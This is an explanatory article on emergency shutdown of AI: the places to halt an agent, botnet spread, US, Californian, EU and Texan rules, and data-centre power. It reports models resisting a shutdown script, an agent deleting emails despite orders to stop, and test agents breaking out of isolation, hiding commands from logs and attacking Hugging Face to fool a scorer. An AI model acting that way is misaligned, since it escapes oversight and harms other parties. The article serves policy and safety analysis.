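# Kill switches and botnet-resistant security as emergency measures against advanced AI

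## What a shutdown would have to stop

A kill switch for artificial intelligence is any prepared means of stopping an AI system quickly, such as a software command, a cut network cable or a breaker on a power line. Interest in such switches comes from the possibility of a rogue AI, a system that acts outside human control and against what its developers or users intended. The wider worry is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Governments and companies might respond by shutting down the model, the data centre that runs it, the electricity grid or the internet. They can also secure ordinary computers, phones and routers in advance so that a rogue system cannot take them over. This security supports the kill switch, which only works on machines that people can find and reach.

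### "Just unplug it"

The most common reply to worries about rogue AI is that people could simply unplug it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them". *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes officials at the British Foreign Office asking its author the same question.

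Shutting down an AI system often works. In early 2026 Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating software) behave as intended, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk. It continued despite her repeated instructions to stop, until she did what Fortune (2026) described as the digital equivalent of pulling the plug. A far larger shutdown came that June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The law professor Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that the company withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

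In both cases, whoever wanted the shutdown could reach the part that had to be stopped. Whether a shutdown works depends mostly on that access. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, who calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" and a global one "an almost impossible thing to do". Vermeer thinks local measures would have been enough for the incidents so far.

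### What a running system needs

A trained model is a file of numbers, called model weights, that does nothing while stored on a disk. To get output from it (inference), someone has to load the file onto suitable processors (compute) and supply electricity. The machine also needs a network connection if the output is to affect anything beyond it.

An agent has one more part, an ordinary program that passes text to the model, reads the model's output and carries out the instructions in it. Perez relies heavily on this division. When a model is asked to send an email, it only outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. Output in which a model resists shutdown therefore accomplishes nothing by itself, and whatever the model produces, an operator can stop the program by conventional means, such as revoking its passwords or closing its account. This is probably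 the best technical argument for optimism about unplugging. It holds as long as people control every permission the program uses, which is already uncertain. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents have acquired and used credentials and accounts unknown to their operators.

A shutdown would also have to stop any copies of the model. Copying the weights to other hardware creates a second system with its own processors, power and network connection, and nothing done to the original affects it. Running a model takes far less compute than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that many small, inconspicuous facilities could therefore run a system that only a few large ones could have trained. A government that watched only those large facilities would miss most of the places where a stolen copy could run.

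### Six places to interrupt it

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent. They are ordered below from the model down to the electricity, but the order is not a procedure for shutting a system down.

| Site | What a halt there stops | What it leaves | Who usually controls the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Any further output | Instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
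| Interfaces to tools and services | Access to a particular tool | The program, which may retry, use another tool or take another route | The firm deploying the agent |
| The program's server | The program | The model, still available to other users; the program can also start again elsewhere | Deploying firm or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | Answers from the model | The program, with its tool requests already sent | Model provider |
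| The compute hardware | Use of the processors | Chips already sold, since export controls govern buying them and not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Equipment on that supply | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere | Utility or data centre |

Suppose a retailer's agent starts placing absurd orders with suppliers. Stopping the model's output prevents further bad decisions, but orders already waiting in the program still go out. If the agent is cut off from one supplier's website, it may order from another. Shutting down the retailer's server stops this agent but leaves the model serving every other customer, so it is enough only if the fault lay in the retailer's set-up and not in the model.

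Commercial products already work at the interface level. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the halt stays in effect even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can only be true of credentials the company knows about.

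Halts at lower levels are blunter and harder to get around. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if none arrived. This is a dead man's switch, which shuts a system down unless people keep renewing its permission to run. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed something similar in 2024, called an operating licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but that engineers would have to harden them against tampering and countries would have to agree to put them in all cutting-edge AI chips. Cutting the electricity needs no special chip, but it can corrupt the logs that investigators would want afterwards, and it does not erase the weights, which are still on the disk when the power returns.

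Halting an AI at any of the six sites does not recall a message, reverse a payment or restore a record on somebody else's computer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Based on that episode, Perez adds another site to the list, the channel through which a group of agents communicate.

The column on control may matter more than the others. Different firms usually run the program and the model, and neither owns the power station, so a complete stop needs several organisations to act together. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and company frameworks and found none that provides for a halt at several sites at once. None of those in force covers the deployment's servers, the compute hardware or the power supply, and the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would not cover them either.

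His survey of past incidents suggests that people seldom stop a harmful system. Two language models coded 1,213 cases from the AI Incident Database and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. People mostly lacked the legal authority to intervene in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, and the technical means to do so in cases involving physical harms and AI agents.

### Data centres and personal computers

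A shutdown at any of the six sites requires responders to know which machines to go to. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider the case where they don't in a short appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. They consider shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" if the system is running only in data centres. If it has spread widely over personal computers and other machines outside data centres, they think it unclear whether anyone could shut it down. For that case, they suggest studying cutting parts of the electricity grid, using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, and "pervasive cyber weapons". Each of these would also affect many people whose computers were not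 involved.

Much of the difficulty would be in finding the system. Responders would have to work out which physical hardware it is running on, for instance from its IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. They would hope to trace it to a handful of data centres. But there might be many copies on consumer machines, and Barnett and colleagues allow that finding them all could be "effectively impossible". They present this as an initial list, without trials or cost estimates, so their view on personal computers is an informed judgment. Vermeer's contrast between local and global cut-offs is consistent with that view.

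The same appendix proposes ways to limit the spread. Cloud providers, financial services and online work platforms could check that their customers are human. Security teams could look for software flaws and fix them before a rogue system used them, and governments could campaign to persuade people not to cooperate with one. Ordinary computer security is therefore part of the shutdown plan, because every device that a rogue system cannot enter helps to keep it in data centres, where kill switches work.

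Two terms from computer security describe the spread. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine and usually does some damage, according to Pennsylvania Homeland Security's glossary. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that obey a remote operator. The word combines "robot" and "network", according to *Botnet*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency. *Botnet*, from the engineering association IEEE, stresses that each device keeps working normally as far as its owner can tell, which is why owners are poor at reporting the problem. A worm can build a botnet. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, built one from millions of machines, according to IEEE.

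A leading AI model may be unable to run on a botnet, because the largest models need more memory and faster processors than most household devices have. But the program that drives an agent is small, and could sit on a hijacked laptop while calling a model that runs somewhere else. Smaller models may also become good enough. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to MIRI's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a scenario in which an escaped AI runs "much smaller and more efficient copies on stolen computers". Barnett and colleagues hope that any monitoring of computers could exempt consumer machines, unless dangerous models have already spread or have come to need very little compute. How worrying the botnet scenario is depends largely on whether dangerous models come to need that little compute.

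Stopping such a spread can mean containment or eradication. Containment keeps a rogue AI from spreading or acting further, without necessarily removing it. Eradication removes every working or dormant copy, so that people can safely restore services. A power cut can at best contain the AI, because if one copy of the weights survives on a backup drive, someone or something can start it again.

### Resistance, speed, copying and dependence

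The best-known reason to expect difficulty in shutting down an advanced AI system is that the system might resist. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent keeps running, so a capable agent would tend to avoid shutdown whatever its goal was. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that this argument needs further assumptions. An agent may have several goals, including human welfare, and a catastrophe would badly set back many of them. To predict resistance in the cases that matter, one has to specify the agent's goals and how it weighs them.

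The experiments are consistent with both views. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. With an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by telling them how to shut themselves down. These are 2025 models doing a harmless task, and Thorstad is right that the results are little evidence about catastrophes. But an instruction is a poor kill switch, whatever one thinks about the larger argument. Perez points out that most models in Schlatter's experiments resisted more when the instruction to allow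 shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing orders to the model.

Some obstacles to shutting down an AI system would remain even if it never resisted. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* examines what makes anything hard to switch off, regardless of motive, using examples such as pandemics and large banks. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise list distributed systems, human dependence and the problem of detection as reasons an off switch may not be enough.

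The simplest obstacle to a shutdown is speed. Colgan and colleagues note in a footnote that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if a system can set itself up on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Detection itself takes time and may fail altogether. Anthropic tested the automated monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an early-2026 model, by running 40 specially designed simulated attacks past the monitor ten times each. Axios reports that the monitor missed half of the attacks on all ten tries and caught only eight of the 40 every time.

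Copying makes a shutdown harder the longer it is delayed. A program that doubled its copies every hour would have about a thousand after ten hours and a million after twenty, so a shutdown would be easiest early on, when there is least to notice. Good engineering also makes a shutdown harder, because designers of large online services deliberately remove any single point whose failure would bring the service down, and some even plan for somebody pulling out a power lead. People make copies too, through theft, leaks or open release. Developers might one day tie a model's weights to particular hardware so that a leaked file would be hard to run elsewhere, but Barnett and colleagues rate the technology's readiness as low.

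Dependence on an AI system puts pressure on the people who can shut it down. Once hospitals, banks or suppliers rely on the system, turning it off does harm, and those who would suffer have reason to object. The essay predicted that emotional attachment to AI companions would produce as much of this pressure as economic need. Companies also have a financial reason to keep their systems running. If Anyone Builds It doubts that firms would willingly turn off their revenue streams, and Vermeer told Hall that the incentives work against using a kill switch even where building one is trivial. The June 2026 withdrawal shows that a firm will take its models offline under a government order. Anthropic complied while disputing the grounds, and the models were fully back in service on July 1, nineteen days later.

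## The July 2026 break-in and the AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Two days after OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, partly in response to the break-in. The bill's powers are only worth having if they could stop agents like these sooner, so the incident is a natural test of the bill.

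### How people noticed the break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find a flaw in software and write a working exploit for it. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate each agent from the internet and the other agents. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells, played a smaller part.

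For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages, and that about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. The agents hoped to learn from data on Hugging Face how the test's automated scorer worked, so they could fool it. They had already worked out the correct answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

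OpenAI's response was outside the METR team's remit, so the dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI asked CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate the report's key findings.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
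| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network, and staff trace it to an ExploitGym run | Nothing; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Agents overload an internal software store, and staff find that they have taken administrator control of it | OpenAI takes the store offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests, and agents are back on the internet within a day | Nothing |
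| July 11–13 | Agents are inside Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cuts them off on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents they were | Nothing further |
| July 19 | A further alert at OpenAI concerns its own network | OpenAI starts stopping ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face work out that they are investigating the same agents | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym and cuts network access |
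| July 23–29 | OpenAI traces the remaining uses of the research model and its relatives | OpenAI shuts them down |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate real threats from routine alerts. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It later said the agents were in its systems for "roughly two and a half days" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*). But the attack was already fading when Hugging Face ended it. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including all the main coordinators they had identified, stopped at about the same time early on July 12, but they could not establish why.

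It then took another week to find out whose agents they were. Hugging Face wrote on July 16 that the attackers might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or one that anybody could download. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about odd activity inside the company. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this is how OpenAI found out that it was responsible, nine days after the agents first got in.

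In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, but the company needed Hugging Face's help to discover the break-in there.

OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have led it to respond sooner. The team that noticed the message board in May did not convey its significance to the people who led the response in July. Those people rebuilt the software store on July 6, which happened to wipe the board, but the agents had set up a new one by July 8.

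### How long OpenAI took to shut the models down

The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Overnight, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported that all uses of the research model's family were shut down by July 23. On July 25 it stopped training and inference for the research model and its derivatives, and on July 29 it shut down one more saved version, which was still in light use.

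The last known running version stopped ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI owned the machines and its staff wanted the models off. Some of the delay was probably due to a lack of urgency, because the agents had lost most of their network access on July 20. But the late discovery suggests that OpenAI did not have a complete list of where its models were running. Outsiders looking for copies on other people's computers would have a much harder job.

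Stopping one model would not have been enough either. Some of the agents active on July 19 ran on a different unreleased model, and they regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage. If OpenAI had shut down the original research model on July 13, those keys would still have been there for the next one. Commercial agent kill switches, such as the MuleSoft product that blocks an agent's known credentials, would also have had trouble stopping these agents, because they were using credentials they had found online and accounts they had made for themselves.

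After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they should now pause the activity. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. It believes its current monitoring, which checks the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

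OpenAI may well be right, although it reached this view after the event, when it knew what to look for. Staff received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and let the run continue. The 30-minute rule is probably the more important change because it settles what staff should do when they are unsure.

Monitoring also needs accurate records, and the accounts of how accurate they were are hard to reconcile. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had disguised a command or its result. All the cases they saw were small in scale, but they could not rule out having missed larger ones.

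### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give new powers to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which would act through the head of its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at the market price of cloud computing. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use do not count. DHS would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the bill's scope could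 change a lot. The revenue test may need to change, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. On a strict reading, its developer would not be covered unless it also had an older model that qualified.

Within the same 90 days, DHS would have to make covered companies maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or DHS considers a risk;
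- shut the system down.

The third is the most selective, because a company could cut off everyone using its model for a certain kind of hacking and leave its other customers alone. The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. It also sets no time limit for using the switch and does not require companies to test it, though DHS might add both requirements in its rules.

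*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) summarizes the bill as a graduated framework that starts with slowing a system down. The bill's text is weaker, since DHS only has to "consider" requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

DHS could order a company to act after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of four kinds of "covered incident" had occurred. The first is sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down. The second is unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The third is an AI hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and the fourth is a "loss-of-control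 scenario". All four exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It gives four examples:

- disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting;
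- changing its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission;
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

This is much broader than the usual meaning of loss of control, because it doesn't require control to be hard to regain. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails would arguably qualify if its model was large enough.

An order could include any of the four shutdown measures, as long as it was proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model weights and operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance, by inspection if necessary, and report to Congress. Preserving the weights makes this containment rather than eradication, so investigators could study the model and the company could restart it if it won an appeal.

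The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At $20 million a day, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days, while the largest developers could afford the fines for much longer.

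Outside emergencies, companies would have to report covered incidents to DHS within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The sponsors hope this will help people learn from failures, but non-public information in the reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

The bill has not become law. *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), an article on Lieu's website, reports that Lieu called in an August 6 interview for the bill to pass before the end of the year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that Congress had not agreed on any federal framework for AI, which leaves AI regulation to state laws and general statutes. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

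### Shutdown rules in California and the European Union

California came close to enacting a similar law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping a model's training and the operation of the model and any derivatives under the developer's control. Developers would have needed this ability before training began, whether or not they ever sold the model. They would also have had to write down the conditions for using it. However, the bill gave no agency an emergency power to order a shutdown.

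Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing partly that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold. California's later law on advanced AI, SB 53, left out the shutdown duty.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, covers AI systems in "high-risk" uses such as hiring or running critical infrastructure. The person overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This rule suits a faulty system at one workplace, because the person who can stop the system can also see what it is doing, and the requirement for a safe state addresses the harm that an abrupt stop might cause. But it doesn't stop the underlying model,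 which may be serving thousands of other customers. Article 93 separately lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Neither rule would have helped much in July, because the Act generally exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market.

### The order against Anthropic in June

The US government had already shown that it could take leading models offline without a kill switch law. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which, according to Lieu's office, had very advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. The order covered only foreign nationals, but the company withdrew both models for everyone.

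Turning the models off was easier than restoring them, which took until July 1. Conditions for the shutdown were about as favourable as they could be, because the government knew which company to call, the models ran on servers that the company could control, and Anthropic complied even though it disagreed. The order tested whether a government could keep customers from using a model, but not whether anyone could halt agents that were already breaking into other companies' computers.

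Lieu's office complains that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law", and presents the bill as a solution to both the June and July problems. The bill is poorly suited to the June case, because its emergency power lets DHS act only after a covered incident, and a model that is merely very good at hacking has not caused one. The bill might still have made the response more targeted, since companies would have to be able to suspend users who risked breaking the law, but Anthropic would have needed a way to find out its users' nationalities.

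### Objections to the bill

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it is still dangerously unclear who would use AI kill switches, what they would turn off and when. The bill does specify who, naming the Secretary of Homeland Security. It is weak on when, because its definition of a loss-of-control scenario could cover many ordinary malfunctions. Orders must be proportionate, which limits how harshly DHS could respond to a minor malfunction, but the bill leaves DHS to judge what is proportionate.

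This discretion also makes abuse easier. The same official would decide that an incident had occurred, choose the remedy and hear the first appeal while the model stayed off. An administration that wanted to punish a developer could do a lot of damage before a court ruled. Lieu replies that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The June order supports him to some extent, since the bill would at least require a finding that something had gone wrong, a report to Congress and a route to court. But the bill would not stop the government from using export controls again to avoid those safeguards.

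Shutting down a widely used model would also harm the people who rely on it. The bill directs DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require backups. It also entitles users to a notice, though perhaps only after the model has been shut down. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that a reliable brake makes it possible to go faster, because customers will trust AI with more important work if its developer can stop it. If he is right, a shutdown would also disrupt more important work.

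Hugging Face's investigators needed a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The commercial models they tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights are public, and ran it on its own machines. It now advises other defenders to have such a model ready. An order that shut down a leading commercial model during an attack could likewise leave unprepared defenders without a model to analyse it.

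GLM-5.2 also illustrates the bill's most serious gap, which is that a developer cannot turn off a model once its weights are public. The bill may not cover a developer that only publishes weights and offers no hosted service. An order to a developer would not affect a stolen copy either. DHS would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updated the definitions, but a wider definition would not give a developer control over copies that other people already have.

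Lieu's argument for acting now is that "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers keep the weights private, are the ones already hacking other companies. This is a reasonable defence of the bill, because those models are the most capable and the easiest to switch off. It may not stay reasonable for long, because OpenAI expects many other models, including openly available ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, supports the bill but says the risk of human extinction will require more work.

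The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The poll is good evidence that the idea is popular, but it provides little evidence about whether voters would accept this particular division of power or the loss of a service they use.

### Whether the bill would have stopped the July attack

If the bill and its rules had been in force by the spring of 2026, OpenAI would almost certainly have been a covered company because of its commercial models. It is less clear whether the law would have covered the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI never offered to customers. The duty to maintain a shutdown ability refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which probably includes an internal model if it cost enough to develop.

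The exception for testing is a bigger problem. ExploitGym was a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that nothing its agents did was a covered incident. DHS could have replied that the test ended where Hugging Face's servers began, and that an environment from which hundreds of agents had escaped was hardly controlled. That reply is strong, but the bill does not settle the matter, and the two sides might have spent days arguing about it. The exception sensibly protects developers from a shutdown order for finding dangerous behaviour in the laboratory, but as written it may also protect a developer whose experiment escapes.

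Even without the exception, the 15-day reporting deadline would have been too long. If the 15 days had started when OpenAI connected the two investigations on July 20, its report would have been due on August 4, after it had shut everything down. If they had started when staff found the administrator-level compromise on July 5, the report would have been due on July 20. Only the warnings in May and on June 27 came more than 15 days before the attack ended, and the staff involved did not think then that they had an incident to report.

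DHS could not easily have found out for itself. Hugging Face informed law enforcement, but until July 20 it did not know which company's models had attacked it, and a shutdown order must be addressed to a specific company. By then the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for a week. An order that day would have reached a company that was already stopping its tests.

The bill would probably have made more difference to the clean-up. Its duty to maintain a shutdown ability has no exception for testing and does not depend on an order. To comply, OpenAI might have needed a list of where its models were running and a way to stop them all at once. It started developing a company-wide tool for halting tests only after the attack. With such a tool, staff might have stopped the last version of the research model before July 29, and might have shut down the tests on July 19 before the agents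 read so many secrets.

Such a tool could have prevented the break-in only if somebody had decided to use it. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had traced the suspicious activity to a particular test and could have stopped it, but no rule required them to. The AI Kill Switch Act would not have created such a rule, but SB 1047 would at least have required OpenAI to decide in advance what would justify a shutdown.

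## Cutting power to data centres and to the grid

The shutdowns of June and July 2026 relied on companies that still controlled their own servers. If an operator lost that control or refused to use it, somebody could cut the electricity instead, which requires no password or understanding of the model. This is harder than it sounds because engineers design data centres to keep running when the electricity fails.

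### How a data centre runs without the grid

A large data centre normally draws its electricity from the high-voltage transmission network. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) sits between that connection and the servers, and takes over at once if the grid supply fails or dips. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes three UPS designs. Some sites have large central units, each of which can switch two to five megawatts (MW) of equipment to batteries. Others have thousands of units of three to four kilowatts, mounted in the server racks. The third design has no batteries. Instead, a heavy flywheel keeps a generator turning while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

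The batteries only have to last through a brief disturbance or until the diesel generators start, and the generators can run for as long as they have fuel. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes what happens when the grid supply dips. A switch operates within a fraction of a cycle of the alternating current, the batteries take the load, a signal goes to the generators, and the building "keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

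Some sites need the grid even less, because they have their own power plants, often gas turbines. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has included provisions for on-site generation in its new process for connecting large customers. It told Utility Dive that sites with no grid connection would generally fall outside that process, though the state might still require them to register. A grid operator couldn't cut power to these sites, so somebody would have to stop the turbines or close the gas pipeline.

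### What someone would have to switch off

The order of the steps matters because each source of power takes over automatically when another fails. Opening the grid breaker first would just start the generators. With the operator's help, a sensible order would be:

1. Disable the automatic start of the backup generators, and stop any power plant on the site.
2. Disconnect the grid supply, after warning the grid operator.
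3. Switch off the output of each UPS, or wait for the batteries to run down.

The main Texas rules apply to sites that draw 75 MW or more. If all the power at a 75 MW site passes through central UPS units of two to five megawatts, staff have 15 to 38 units to switch off. If it passes through units in the racks, there are roughly 19,000 to 25,000, and it would be quicker to cut the supply further up and let the batteries drain.

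How long the site could run on diesel depends on how much fuel its tanks hold and how much equipment stays on. Texas law counts a site as having backup if its generators can carry at least half its demand, and half of this site's demand is 37.5 MW. If the tanks hold enough fuel for 24 hours at that output, halving the load would make the fuel last about two days, and a tanker delivery would extend that. A rogue AI that needed only a small part of the site's processors could therefore keep running much longer than the whole site could.

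Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off button that disconnects the UPS along with the incoming supply, mainly to protect firefighters. This is probably the closest thing to the big red button people imagine, but each one covers only a single room. Cutting the cooling would also stop the servers, since they shut down when they overheat, but it is slow and could damage them.

Cutting power is easier if the switches work by hand. An AI that had broken into a building's control system might reverse a command sent over the network, but it could not close a breaker that only a person can move. For similar reasons, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends physical controls that let people rapidly shut down energy infrastructure.

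### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has come closest to creating a switch for large data centres, although its legislators were worried about electricity shortages, not AI. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that during a long freeze in February 2021, millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites "hummed along". The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in 2025, is partly meant to prevent a repeat. It contains four powers over large electricity users.

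| Power | Whom it covers | When it applies | Whether the computers may stay on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to use backup or cut demand | New or expanded sites above 75 MW whose backup can carry at least half their demand | When a shortage remains after ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy | Yes, on backup power |
| Cut-off during forced outages | Customers connected at transmission voltage after 2025, except certain critical industrial and gas sites | When utilities have to cut off customers to save the grid | Yes, since the law does not forbid backup power |
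| Conditions on sharing a power station | New large sites attached to power stations that already existed in September 2025 | During events that the state specifies when it approves the arrangement | Depends on the conditions |
| Paid reductions | Volunteers with a demand of at least 75 MW | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | Yes, on backup power |

The state's Public Utility Commission may lower the 75 MW threshold for the first power. The clause on forced outages sets no minimum size, although Utility Dive reports that the 75 MW threshold applies there too. The clause is the most like a physical switch because it requires utilities to install any necessary cut-off equipment before the customer connects.

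Under the first power, ERCOT orders the local utility to make the customer either start its generators or reduce its load. In a shortage, both options free the same amount of electricity for everyone else. But in an AI emergency, a data centre that complied by starting its generators would still be running the AI.

*New Market Facing Functionalities* (Hartmann and Badri, 2026) describes the control-room software that ERCOT is building to issue these orders. An operator selects a group of large sites and enters how many megawatts to shed, how much notice to give and when the order ends. The software then picks sites from the group at random and sends them instructions. Another screen compares each site's reduction with its target.

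This is a fair way to share out a shortage, but it would need changes before anyone could use it against a rogue AI. Responders would have to pick a particular building. They would also need a way to check inside it, because demand on the grid falls whether the site has shut down or switched to diesel. The software also ends each order automatically at the time the operator entered, so a rogue AI could get its power back if the operator forgot the deadline.

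The system is also unfinished. ERCOT planned to have a first version running by the end of June 2026 for data centres that share existing power stations, and to add orders to use backup generators later in the year. In September, ERCOT's *Workshop to share proposed operational framework for implementing SB6-related Large Load curtailments* (2026) invited companies to an October meeting on the draft rules. DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026) reports that the commission did adopt its standards for connecting large customers in September, after dropping a non-refundable fee. Some sites already face individual conditions. In July, the state approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that it cut its demand rapidly in grid emergencies. Wilden's *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (2026) suggests that the order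 could become a template.

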